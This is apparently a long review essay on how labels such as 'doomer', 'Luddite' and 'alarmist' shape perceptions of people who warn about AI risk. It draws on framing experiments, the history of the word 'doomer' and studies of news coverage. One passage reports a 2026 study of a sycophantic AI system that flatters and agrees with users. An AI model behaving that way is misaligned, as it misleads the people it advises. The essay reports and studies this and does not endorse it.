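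It is hard to say how much of that drop the label caused. The dismissive statement also told people outright that the belief was unjustified. And because it denied the theory instead of asserting it, the researchers had to reverse the scale. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, and they would count as believers if they read the plain statement and as disbelievers if they read the dismissive one.

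Wood's results are also a poor guide to how a label affects a person's reputation. Wood suggested that the phrase "conspiracy theory" may have some glamour from films in which the hero exposes a plot, while the conspiracy theorists in those films tend to be paranoid and antisocial. The label might therefore damage a believer's reputation more than it reduces belief in the theory. It might also have more effect in front of other people than in an anonymous survey, where nobody risks looking foolish. Both points could apply to "doomer", which is a name for a person and which people mostly use in public.

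### Rude comments and the "nasty effect"

Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014), in *The "Nasty Effect"*, studied rudeness from people commenting on an article, rather than from its writer or subject. They showed a representative sample of Americans a neutral text about nanosilver, tiny particles of silver that kill bacteria. Some participants saw polite reader comments below the text, and others saw comments that expressed the same reactions rudely. The researchers wanted to know how the rudeness would affect "lurkers", who read online discussions without joining in.

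Scientific American's *More on rudeness, civility, and the care and feeding of online conversations* quotes figures that the team presented in 2013, from a survey of 2,338 people. They concern participants who were already wary of nanotechnology:

| Comments | Saw low risk | Saw high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 43% | 46% |
| Rude | 32% | 52% |

Rudeness made wary readers more worried. Supporters of nanotechnology, however, saw less risk after rude comments than after polite ones, according to the blog post *On Online Trolls and Blogs* (2013). Religious and less religious readers also diverged in how much risk they saw. Knowing more about the technology did not significantly change the effect of rudeness.

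Anderson and colleagues suggest that people who find a discussion hostile rely on their existing values instead of the information presented. If so, an average across all readers could hide the effect, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. An experiment on the word "doomer" could miss an effect for the same reason if the word made some readers less receptive to the warning and others more receptive.

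The effect may not be robust. In 2020, researchers at the University of Zurich published a replication, *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* ("Does the nasty effect exist?"), which added nuclear power as a second topic. They found no nasty effect for nanotechnology, and found one for nuclear power only in combination with people's prior attitudes. But they had 162 participants, or about 40 per group if split evenly between the two topics and two tones. That is enough to reliably detect only a difference of 0.6 standard deviations or more, so neither result is strong evidence.

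In a larger and more recent experiment on insults aimed at scientists themselves, 1,246 German internet users saw two social media posts by invented scientists. Half also saw abusive replies, including one asking which "fake university" the scientist had graduated from and another calling the scientist ugly. On a five-point scale, trust in the scientists averaged 3.65 without the replies and 3.39 with them, a fall of about 0.3 standard deviations. The fall was larger among men and among people who already resented academic elites.

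The insults did not make people less likely to believe a claim by one of the scientists that rising carbon dioxide levels threaten human nutrition. Nor did they lower trust in scientists in general. Participants read the claim later in the questionnaire, separately from the abuse, which may explain why they were no less likely to believe it. The comparison group saw no replies, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of abuse from that of any negative reply.

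### "Alarmist", "sceptic" and "denier"

The dispute over climate change has produced the labels most like "doomer" and others used in the AI dispute. *Embracing and resisting climate identities in the Australian press* traces how newspapers presented people who doubted mainstream climate science. A 1990 article described the American atmospheric physicist Richard Lindzen's objections to the "doomsday scenario" and "doomsday predictions" of other climate scientists. This language made the predictions look like religious prophecy and gave the doubters an identity as people who resisted alarmism.

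Howarth and Sharman (2015), in *Labeling opinions in the climate debate*, reviewed the academic literature on these names. They concluded that labels serve to "isolate, exclude, ignore, and dismiss" people on every side, including labels that academics invent in the hope of being more precise. In an article for The Conversation, *Deniers vs alarmists*, they explain how they think this happens:

- Labels have insulting undertones and encourage stereotypes, so people pay attention to who is speaking rather than to why that person holds the view.
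- Labels name only the extremes. The groups at each end become more attached to their identities, while people who have not taken a side have no name at all.
- Labels fix opinions that might otherwise change. Once an opponent is a "denier" or a "warmist", there seems to be no need to hear the rest of the argument.
- Labels are too crude to capture what people think. A "sceptic" may doubt the temperature record or only a particular policy, and scepticism is in any case something that scientists are supposed to practise.

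These mechanisms are plausible, but a literature review cannot establish how strong they are, or whether the labels cause hostility or merely express it. Douglas and colleagues found that people apply "conspiracy theory" to what they already disbelieve, so the labels may merely express hostility that already exists.

Searches of the web and the medical database PubMed found no experiment that called the same person an "alarmist", "sceptic" or "denier" in one version of a text and something neutral in another. Researchers have instead varied the name of the problem. In one American survey experiment, described in an article by the British Psychological Society, 60.2 percent of conservatives accepted that "climate change" was happening, but only 44.0 percent accepted that "global warming" was. The article adds that follow-up studies had fairly mixed results. Schwartz's *Climate Change Label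 Leads to Climate Science Acceptance* reports a later study at Cornell University in which the difference between the two terms again came from Republicans.

"Global warming" and "climate change", like "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", do not mean quite the same thing, since a cold winter seems to count against warming but not against change. Readers also learn nothing from a problem's name about the honesty or judgment of the person describing it.

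### Why accusations and labels may work differently

In Barnes's experiments, an accusation of a conflict of interest lowered belief in a scientist's claim, while in Wood's, the label "conspiracy theory" did not measurably lower belief. The simplest explanation is that an accusation gives readers a reason for distrust. If readers learn that a manufacturer paid a scientist, they can see how the scientist's claim might be wrong. Readers who see "conspiracy theories" in a headline learn only what the headline writer thinks of the claim.

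An experiment on chatbots gives this some support. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a study of 2,610 people who interacted with a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. Participants saw no warning, a notice that the system was AI, a notice that it was sycophantic, or a notice that also described the impact of sycophancy. The AI notice did not significantly change what people thought of the system. The two notices that mentioned sycophancy made it seem less objective, among other things, but did little to reduce the influence of its advice.

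This explanation does not account for all of Barnes's results. Sloppiness and a poor education are also reasons to doubt a scientist's findings, but neither allegation had a clear effect. Barnes and colleagues point to a theory that divides trust into ability, benevolence and integrity. On this view, people care more about whether a scientist is honest and well-meaning than about whether the scientist is competent.

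Participants may instead have discounted hearsay. The accusations about honesty came with better support than those about competence. Participants read that investigators had found fraud and that a company had employed the scientist, but only that colleagues "feel" the scientist is sloppy and that the university has a certain "reputation". The experiment therefore cannot separate the two explanations.

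The two explanations lead to different predictions about AI. If integrity matters most, "fearmonger" and "shill" should do more damage than "alarmist" or "doomer", which do not question a person's honesty. If supporting facts matter most, none of these words should do much damage alone, and "shill" should hurt only when the accuser can name a payment. People who say that AI companies warn of disaster for profit can at least point out that the companies sell AI.

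Differences in what the experiments measured may also explain why attacks on competence had no clear effect in Barnes and colleagues' study, while abuse of German scientists, some of which concerned competence, lowered trust. Barnes and colleagues measured belief in a claim, which did not fall in the German experiment either. Perhaps contempt for a speaker lowers trust in that person without changing many minds about the subject. That would still matter to someone who warns about AI and wants to be heard again, or to a critic of AI worry whom readers have come to see as a crank.

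### The missing experiment on "doomer"

A limited search found no experiment that swaps "doomer" or "doomsayer" for a neutral word in a story about AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, mentions "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling in an online debate that had begun to turn tribal. Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and did not test how the words affect readers.

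The test would not be difficult. Researchers could write two short news articles about invented people, one who warns that AI may cause a catastrophe and one who argues that such fears are exaggerated. Each article would have three versions, which makes six groups:

| Version | Article about a warner | Article about a critic of AI worry |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "AI researcher" | "AI researcher" |
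| Label | "AI doomer" | "AI accelerationist" |
| Accusation | "AI researcher", who is a paid consultant to a firm that sells AI safety tests | "AI researcher", who is a paid consultant to a firm that sells AI |

The noun would appear in the headline and once in the text. Further down, all six versions should describe the person's career in the same words. Otherwise readers of the "doomer" version would not know that the person is a researcher, and the experiment could not separate the effect of the insult from the effect of missing information. The accusation versions would show whether accusing someone of a motive does more damage than calling them a name, and comparing the two articles would show whether labels hurt one side more than the other.

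Participants would state their view of AI risk before reading, so the researchers could look for the kind of split Anderson and colleagues reported. Afterwards, participants would answer questions on belief, trust, support for a particular AI law, and willingness to listen or speak. Competence and honesty would need separate questions.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

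n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the effect in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. For an effect of 0.15, the sum is 15.68 / 0.0225, or about 700 people per group.

| Effect to detect | Comparison | People per group |
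|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | "Welfare" in the 2018 General Social Survey | 11 |
| 0.26 | Median effect in experiments on political framing | 232 |
| 0.20 | The effect that Wood's second experiment aimed to detect | 392 |
| 0.15 | Smallest effect of interest in the study of AI warning labels | 697 |
| 0.10 | Roughly the effect of "sloppy" in Barnes's experiments | 1,568 |

An effect of 0.15 is small, about a sixth of a point on Wood's seven-point scale. But it is a reasonable target for a single word, and the study of AI warning labels used the same threshold with about 650 people per group. Six groups of 700 would require 4,200 participants. Paying them at the rates Wood and Barnes paid for their online samples, 80 cents and $2.75 a person, would cost between about $3,400 and $11,600.

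Testing four outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. The researchers could choose trust as the main outcome in advance, or apply a stricter threshold to all four and recruit about 990 people per group. Detecting a split like the one over nanosilver would require an even larger sample. If the effect of "doomer" differed by 0.15 between worried and unworried readers, the researchers would need about 2,800 people per group.

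Finding no difference would also be informative. With 700 people per group, an estimate of zero would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.10 standard deviations. That would rule out an effect as large as that of a typical political frame, but perhaps not one as small as that of calling a scientist sloppy.

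## From "Luddite" to "doomer": names for people who warn about AI, 2015 to 2023

Without an experiment on "doomer," the best clue to what readers may take from the word is how people have used it. Before it caught on, critics of AI worry used "Luddite," a name from the Industrial Revolution, as an insult.

### The Luddite Award of 2015

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, published ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award and invited the public to vote for the worst. One nominee was "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. Others included campaigners against "killer robots", a group fighting genetically modified food, and states that had banned red light cameras. ITIF (2015) called such people "neo-Luddites" and said they wanted a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". The next month, ITIF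 (2016) announced that the AI alarmists had won with 27 percent of the vote.

ITIF named the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015) adds Bill Gates of Microsoft. In clips the World Science Festival used at an AI event, Hawking warns that AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Musk guesses that it is probably our biggest existential threat. Musk had also compared developing AI to "summoning the demon".

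Those are alarming words, so people could reasonably argue about whether "alarmist" fitted. "Luddite" was harder to defend. Even Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, said that "of course" Hawking and Musk were not Luddites personally. He called them pioneers and noted how much Musk invested in AI research, but objected that they had given "aid and comfort" to other people's hostility to technology. He feared that doomsday scenarios would frighten politicians and the public into withdrawing support for research. Richard Smalley had made a similar complaint about Drexler and nanotechnology. Both complaints have the same limitation, because a true warning could frighten people just as much as a false one. Atkinson also gave a reason to think the warning premature. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, he wrote that fully autonomous systems were "more like a century than a decade" away, and that this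 should not be debatable.

The two sides were closer than the award suggested. Six months earlier, Atkinson had appeared on a panel with Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, and Nate Soares, who directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the danger from superhuman AI. According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should already be under way but objected to harping on the threat. Soares told the audience that nobody was calling for an end to AI research. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* quoted him as saying, "It's not doom." By 2023, people were citing him as a typical doomer.

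Russell answered the nomination within three days with Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce the risks of AI. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the same concerns in open letters. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, who helped found computer science and control theory, had also thought that superhuman machines could cause trouble. The label fitted these scientists badly, but their eminence doesn't show that the worry was correct.

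Russell and Tegmark had a better answer on funding. During two years of public worry, AI had attracted more investment than ever, including a billion dollars for OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded, though investment might have grown even faster without the warnings. They also denied that they wanted to slow AI research. That became harder to say in 2023, when Tegmark's institute called for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

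In February 2016, ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* attacked the awards as a dishonest way to cut off debate. It compared them to the "Golden Fleece" awards, which Senator William Proxmire used from 1975 to 1988 to ridicule government spending, including research grants. The essay argued that the honest response to an exaggerated worry is to point out the error. But it also remarked that Atkinson had made no known contribution to science and speculated that ITIF wanted to please the technology companies that fund it, neither of which bears on whether AI is dangerous. The essay predicted that if the awards became popular, opponents would respond with "Frankenstein Awards" for reckless enthusiasts. It added that the awards had so far attracted little attention, so the insult probably did Hawking and Musk no harm.

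### What the Luddites wanted

ITIF used "Luddite" to mean an enemy of technological progress. The essay in ACM Ubiquity objected that the original Luddites had not tried to stop all innovation, and Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, also calls their popular image a distortion. The Luddites were skilled English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. They objected to employers who used machines and less-skilled labour to lower wages and make inferior goods. War had cut off foreign markets, food was expensive, and the machines were the easiest thing to attack.

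The Luddites could be precise about their targets. In a declaration dated 1 January 1812, a group of knitters threatened to destroy knitting frames that made "spurious articles", frames whose owners paid less than the agreed rates, and frames whose operators did not receive their wages in coin (*A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*, Marxists Internet Archive). This implies that they would spare frames that made good stockings for proper pay.

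In Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*, Binfield says the Luddites "were totally fine with machines". That seems too generous for Yorkshire, where the men who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears were fighting a machine that did the same work. Some Luddites murdered a mill owner, and a notice from December 1811, reproduced in The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, threatens informers with death. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Ned Ludd never existed, although ITIF described him as "an Englishman who led a movement".

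Comparing Hawking and Musk to the Luddites is misleading because the Luddites were workers protesting against losses they were already suffering from machines in daily use, whereas Hawking and Musk were famous men predicting harm from machines that nobody had built. If the two groups had anything in common, it was that they wanted to put conditions on a technology without abolishing it, which the popular meaning of "Luddite" leaves out.

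### How "doomer" reached AI

"Doomer" was in use on internet forums by 2008 among people who worried about "peak oil", the point after which world oil production would decline. Some of them expected society to collapse soon afterwards. A few called themselves doomers, including a Canadian who advised readers to prepare their homes and consider not having children. Others used the name mockingly. Bull (2009), in *Meet The Doomers*, recommended a newspaper feature on two survivalists to anyone who thought Bull's own website was "nuts" about oil. In the same month, Peak Oil Debunked's *Oil Bull Faltering?* (2009) recalled that many doomers had predicted both a dying economy and ever-rising oil prices, which could not both happen for long.

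In 2018, users of the message board 4chan gave the name "doomer" to a cartoon character, a gloomy man in his twenties who had given up on life. He was one of several caricatures with names modelled on "boomer". Journalists soon applied the word to people who believed that climate change would bring down civilization whatever anyone did. Grist noted that these people might call themselves "realists, preppers, or truth-tellers". The climate scientist Michael Mann complained that such despair led to inaction, just as denial did. Critics of AI doomers usually complain instead that doomers want governments to do far too much.

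People who worried about AI had used the expression "P(doom)", short for the probability of a catastrophe, since at least 2009, at first among themselves. Critics who called them "doomers" in 2023 were therefore building on the group's own vocabulary.

In 2023, the warnings reached a much larger public. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement's signatories included prominent AI researchers and the heads of leading AI companies.

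In April 2023, the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt published *The AI Doomers' Playbook* in Techdirt, which attacked the pause letter and several well-known people who had warned about AI. The article quoted Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who wrote that "AI doomism" was becoming hard to tell from an apocalyptic religion. It also quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubted that robots would take over the world but feared that AI-written misinformation would undermine democracy, and who asked whether that made him a doomer.

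Weiss-Blatt defined a doomer as someone who invents scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, has no evidence for them, has consumed too much science fiction, wants to stop AI because of its godlike power, believes only a chosen few can stop it, and asks frightened people for money. The policy analyst Adam Thierer added a seventh criterion, refusing to consider trade-offs. By this test, Marcus was not a doomer, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, was.

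The definition makes having no evidence part of being a doomer, so calling people doomers assumes that their arguments are bad, which critics would need to prove. Readers who see the word in a headline probably don't know the seven criteria. They may take it to mean anyone who fears an AI catastrophe, and still pick up the suggestion that such people have no evidence.

Other writers used the word less harshly than Weiss-Blatt did. In November 2023, TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* welcomed researchers' criticism of doomers, but allowed that the doomers might have reached their conclusions in good faith and that others were exploiting them.

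### From "worth guarding against" to "nearly certain"

AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer by volunteers and staff who want to prevent an AI catastrophe, distinguishes beliefs that can earn someone the name:

- Extinction from AI is plausible enough to justify some sacrifices to prevent it. Many AI researchers and the heads of some AI companies hold this view, and the one-sentence statement of May 2023 expresses it.
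- Extinction is very likely, but people should still try to prevent it. This is Yudkowsky's view.
- Extinction is inevitable, so trying to prevent it is pointless. Few people believe this about AI, although it is close to what "doomer" means in arguments about climate change.

People have also used "doomer" for those who expect AI to put artists out of work, and for those who think AI is "doomed" to remain unimpressive.

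A critic can answer someone who says catastrophe is likely by showing that it is unlikely. But someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 5 percent can agree that everything will probably turn out well and still want precautions, much as homeowners insure against fires they do not expect. To answer that person, the critic must argue that the chance is negligible or that the precautions would do more harm than good.

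Even people in the same circles disagree about who counts as a doomer. One participant in an online argument about the word had assumed it meant someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent or more. When this person asked other guests at a party, some applied it to anyone who took the danger seriously, even at 5 percent, while others meant only a small group of researchers around MIRI.

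### The argument over whether to say "doomer"

That online argument took place mostly among people interested in AI risk. Those who wanted to drop the word "doomer" objected mainly that it turns a belief that evidence might change into an identity that people defend, and that outsiders had imposed it. They also objected that it sounds like "boomer", which by then was familiar from "OK boomer", a phrase used to dismiss older people's opinions.

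The point about identity resembles what Howarth and Sharman wrote about "denier" and "alarmist" in the climate debate, and it has the same weakness, since nobody has tested it on "doomer". One reply was that social media would divide people into camps whatever words they used. The participant who raised the point also admitted to showing surprise when others gave an unexpected P(doom), which put pressure on them to conform. This is some evidence against the point, since it suggests that friends can create such pressure without a hostile nickname. A nickname may still make the problem worse, because someone who has put up with it for years may be embarrassed to announce a change of mind.

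For the most part, outsiders imposed the name "doomer". Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who studies people working on AI, reported in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* never having heard anyone in AI safety call themselves a doomer. But participants in the online argument reported that people at Berkeley organisations concerned with AI risk used the word in conversation, often without meaning to insult anyone, because it described a recognisable set of views. Some peak-oil doomers had also chosen the name for themselves years earlier.

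The resemblance to "boomer" cannot explain where "doomer" came from, because people on peak-oil forums were already using the word a decade before the cartoon. But it may well affect how people hear the word now. Butterick's *Domination*, an essay on AI risk, has a section headed "OK doomer", a joke that works only for readers who know the phrase "OK boomer".

Defenders of the word "doomer" replied that it was short and descriptive. One of them, who preferred a rude name to an inaccurate one, added that a movement spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme needs a name, and that its members had failed to supply one. They used to speak of "AI safety", but Yudkowsky had rejected that term because he thought it had come to cover fashionable short-term topics. Few others adopted his preferred term, "AI notkilleveryoneism".

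"Doomer" is short, which helps in headlines and posts with a character limit. Its accuracy depends on the person. It fits Yudkowsky, who expects catastrophe, but not somebody who puts the chance at 5 percent. It could also mislead readers who know the word from climate debates, since they may imagine a person who has given up. One participant used it more narrowly, for someone with a high P(doom) who also believes that AI will become dangerous before it has changed the world much and that advanced systems will pursue goals very rationally. That category is useful, but readers would need a footnote to know that "doomer" refers to it.

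The claim that "AI safety" now means something else is weak. Other participants pointed out that the work Yudkowsky had in mind is usually called "AI ethics". TechTarget makes the same distinction, using "AI safety" for concern about long-term and existential risks and "AI ethics" for concern about present harms such as racial bias. "AI safety" does have another drawback as a name for people who warn about AI, because it refers to a field of research, and people can work in that field while thinking that a catastrophe is improbable.

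The group has not agreed on a better name than "doomer", according to AISafety.info. Writers can still say "people who think AI could cause human extinction". One opponent of "doomer" saw the length of this phrase as an advantage, because it makes talking about people slightly more laborious and leaves more reason to talk about their arguments. Headline editors are unlikely to agree, because they have little space.

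### Replacements and attempts to reclaim the word

The simplest proposed substitute was "AI pessimist", but many people are pessimistic about AI without expecting doom. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, researchers known for their work on the present harms of AI, are fiercely critical of the technology and also scornful of warnings about extinction. "Optimist" is no clearer, since someone who fears extinction may be optimistic about a treaty to prevent it. "MIRI-style pessimist" avoids the confusion, but only for readers who know what MIRI is.

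Names that people pick for themselves can be as loaded as the ones their opponents pick. Another suggestion, "AI prepper", brings to mind people who stock bunkers, like the survivalists of the peak-oil years. "AI strategist" is flattering, and a self-described optimist in the discussion found it insulting that the writer who suggested it had likened the other side to extremists.

Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI, proposed replacing the single word with a scale, which AISafety.info reproduces. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The examples in the last column are public estimates by well-known people.

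| Proposed name | Chance of catastrophe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AGI risk fractionalist | Under 2% | Yann LeCun, under 0.01% |
| AGI-wary | About 2–20% | Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, 10% |
| AGI-alarmed | About 20–80% | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, 50% |
| AGI-grim | Over 80% | Eliezer Yudkowsky, over 95% |

The scale usefully places warners and critics on one line, so that Ord and LeCun differ by degree. It also separates Ord from Yudkowsky, whom "doomer" would lump together. But its figures are less comparable than they look. Christiano's 50 percent, from April 2023, was the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Christiano put the chance of extinction alone at about 20 percent. The scale also leaves out what people want done, so Bensinger suggested separate names for views on whether and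 when to build AGI. None of these names has caught on, perhaps because few headline writers ask about such distinctions.

Some people who warn about AI have tried to reclaim the insult instead. Participants in the online argument said that people called doomers sometimes used the word themselves, often in reply to someone who had used it to demean them. Liron Shapira, who hosts a programme called *Doom Debates*, billed a 2025 debate with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, as "VITALIK vs. AI DOOMER". Reclaiming the word may make it less hurtful, but people can still confuse a belief in a 5 percent risk with a belief in near-certain doom. It can also leave more cautious people with a label that only the boldest have accepted.

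### What the word reveals about the speaker

Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at a research centre at Santa Clara University, told TechTarget that "doomer" is "basically a group signifier". He thinks people who use it are aligning themselves with the effective accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible, and placing their target in an opposing group. This fits the finding by Douglas and colleagues that people call a claim a conspiracy theory when they already disbelieve it. Both labels reveal the speaker's opinion, and listeners may react to that opinion as much as to what the label implies about the target.

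Green's claim is too strong as a general rule. Researchers in Berkeley used "doomer" for their colleagues, Shapira used it in a programme title, and Gary Marcus used it when sincerely asking what it meant. The surrounding sentence is probably a clearer sign of a speaker's group than the word itself.

Readers can also be wrong to dismiss someone for using the label. One participant in the online argument advised treating "doomer" as a slur and anyone who says it as uninterested in serious debate. Following that advice would have meant ignoring the defender who chose "rude" over "inaccurate", gave reasons for the choice, and offered to switch as soon as the movement settled on another name.

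## AI in the headlines: news frames and the claim that doomsday talk distracts from present harms

The argument over "doomer" took place mostly among people who follow AI closely. Most other people hear about AI risk from the news. Some critics of the warnings believe that stories about extinction draw the public's and politicians' attention away from the harms AI is already causing. Whether they are right depends partly on what journalists write, which researchers have measured in several ways, and partly on how readers respond, which researchers need experiments to test.

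According to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), articles about AI-related risks rose from 0.31 percent of The Wall Street Journal's output in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022. Simon, in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets and found that AI came up in about 10 percent of coverage between January 2025 and June 2026, far more than climate change did.

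### Danger language before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news from the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India.

"Frame" has a narrower meaning in their work than in Entman's. A semantic frame is a type of situation with a set of roles, which particular words bring to mind. In the question "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" evokes the Warning frame, in which the artists have the role of speaker and the use of such images is the topic. Ryazanov and colleagues looked for danger in five steps:

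1. They extracted every sentence that mentioned AI, 49,120 in all.
2. A computer program labelled the semantic frames in each sentence, using a standard database of frames.
3. From the frames that occurred at least 100 times, the researchers picked out by hand those concerned with danger or risk, or with related subjects such as deception, weapons and crime.
4. They compared how often these frames occurred before and after the launch.
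5. Two people read 400 of the sentences with danger frames, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger, a protection against it, or neither.

Where the table gives two figures, they come from the two readers.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with at least one danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
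| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of danger | 35% and 31% | 64% and 67.5% |
| Danger sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI | 13% and 16% | 28% and 30.5% |

The rise in the first row may be partly an effect of article length. The average article mentioned AI 11.8 times after the launch, up from 8.8, so it had more chances to contain a danger frame. The second row, which does not have this problem, rose by about a quarter. The largest change appeared only when people read the sentences. Before ChatGPT, most sentences about AI and danger did not present AI as the danger, so a count of alarming words would have missed the shift.

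Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that coverage became "much more alarmist", which may be too strong. The Warning frame's share tripled, but a journalist who reports a warning is not necessarily raising an alarm. There were also more warnings to report after ChatGPT's launch, including the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI training. Much of the growth concerned specific abuses that ChatGPT had made easier, such as email fraud and cheating in exams.

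Readers saw more talk of danger mainly because coverage of AI grew. The number of articles in the collection rose from 132 a month to 842. Applying the percentages in the first row to these totals shows that articles with a danger frame rose from about 50 a month to about 377. If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, there would still have been about 317 a month. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true growth could be smaller.

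### Which harms journalists report

Few of the AI dangers reported in the news involve extinction. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarize every negative effect of AI in each article and sort the summaries into categories. It found at least one negative effect in 16,312 articles. An article could count in several categories.

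| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, financial instability, fake news in elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance on AI, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual harassment | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
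| Environmental | Carbon emissions, mining for rare metals | 1.9% |

These are percentages of the articles that reported some harm. Existential risk appeared in fewer than 3 percent of all 42,853 articles about AI that the team gathered. Given these figures, extinction can hardly have pushed job losses or discrimination out of the news. The same can't be said of environmental damage, because existential risk received almost four times as much coverage as it did.

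The percentages are approximate. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's sorting with their own on 1,060 summaries, the model had put about 15 percent in a plainly wrong category. It did so badly on some categories that the researchers left them out. The researchers also couldn't retrieve about three quarters of the articles they had selected, because of paywalls and missing pages.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country comparison by the same team, used a different set of categories, and GPT-4o agreed with the human coders much more closely. One category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20 percent of the American articles. This category covers both extinction and ordinary malfunctions, so the figure doesn't measure doomsday talk. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break, while right-leaning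 outlets wrote about machines that might wipe out humanity.

Discrimination is an even clearer example of one category covering different concerns. It appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9 percent of those from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, while the left-leaning outlets complained that mortgage software turned down applicants of colour.

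Studies of leading newspapers also find more caution than prediction. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek and colleagues, 2026) examined 208 articles from one year of The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The articles covered everyday uses and current effects more than speculative futures, and their tone was more positive when only developers or vendors were discussing their own products. A study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023, described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, found both fascination with systems like ChatGPT and uncertainty about where AI was heading.

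One trend fits the idea of distraction better. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, monitors news reports of incidents in which AI caused harm or could have done. It notes in *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) that these incidents have been getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Other AI news has therefore grown faster. That could be stories about extinction, but it could equally be stories about new products, share prices and data centres.

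### Caution as a habit of North American news

A journalist may write a cautionary story about AI because AI seems dangerous or because the newspaper usually prints cautionary stories. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, tried to separate these two explanations. They took 8,924 articles about AI from 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles that matched the same search terms but were not mainly about AI. They used two language models to state the moral of each story in a sentence and rate its sentiment as negative, neutral or positive.

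Words such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed" were more typical of the morals in North America, while "progress" and "cooperation" were more typical elsewhere. But North American news about AI was more negative in general, with about 33 percent of articles negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. Among the comparison articles, 41 percent were negative in North America and 15 to 25 percent elsewhere.

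North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to have a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same sentiment, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. They infer that most of the caution reflects broader negativity in the region's news. Matching on sentiment probably removes too much of the gap, because a story that warns about AI will often count as negative for that reason. The comparison articles are better evidence of broader negativity, since their negative tone cannot come from worry about AI.

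In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and tweets with interviews of 57 AI professionals. The main moral debate they identified was whether to slow down or speed up AI development. Worry about extinction and worry about present harms can each be a reason to slow down, so this debate does not divide people who hold one worry from people who hold the other.

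### From counting articles to testing readers

None of these counts measures what readers think, a limit Entman warned of for frames in general. Even if alarming coverage and public worry rose together, that would not show that the coverage caused the worry, because people who already worry about AI may choose to read more about its dangers.

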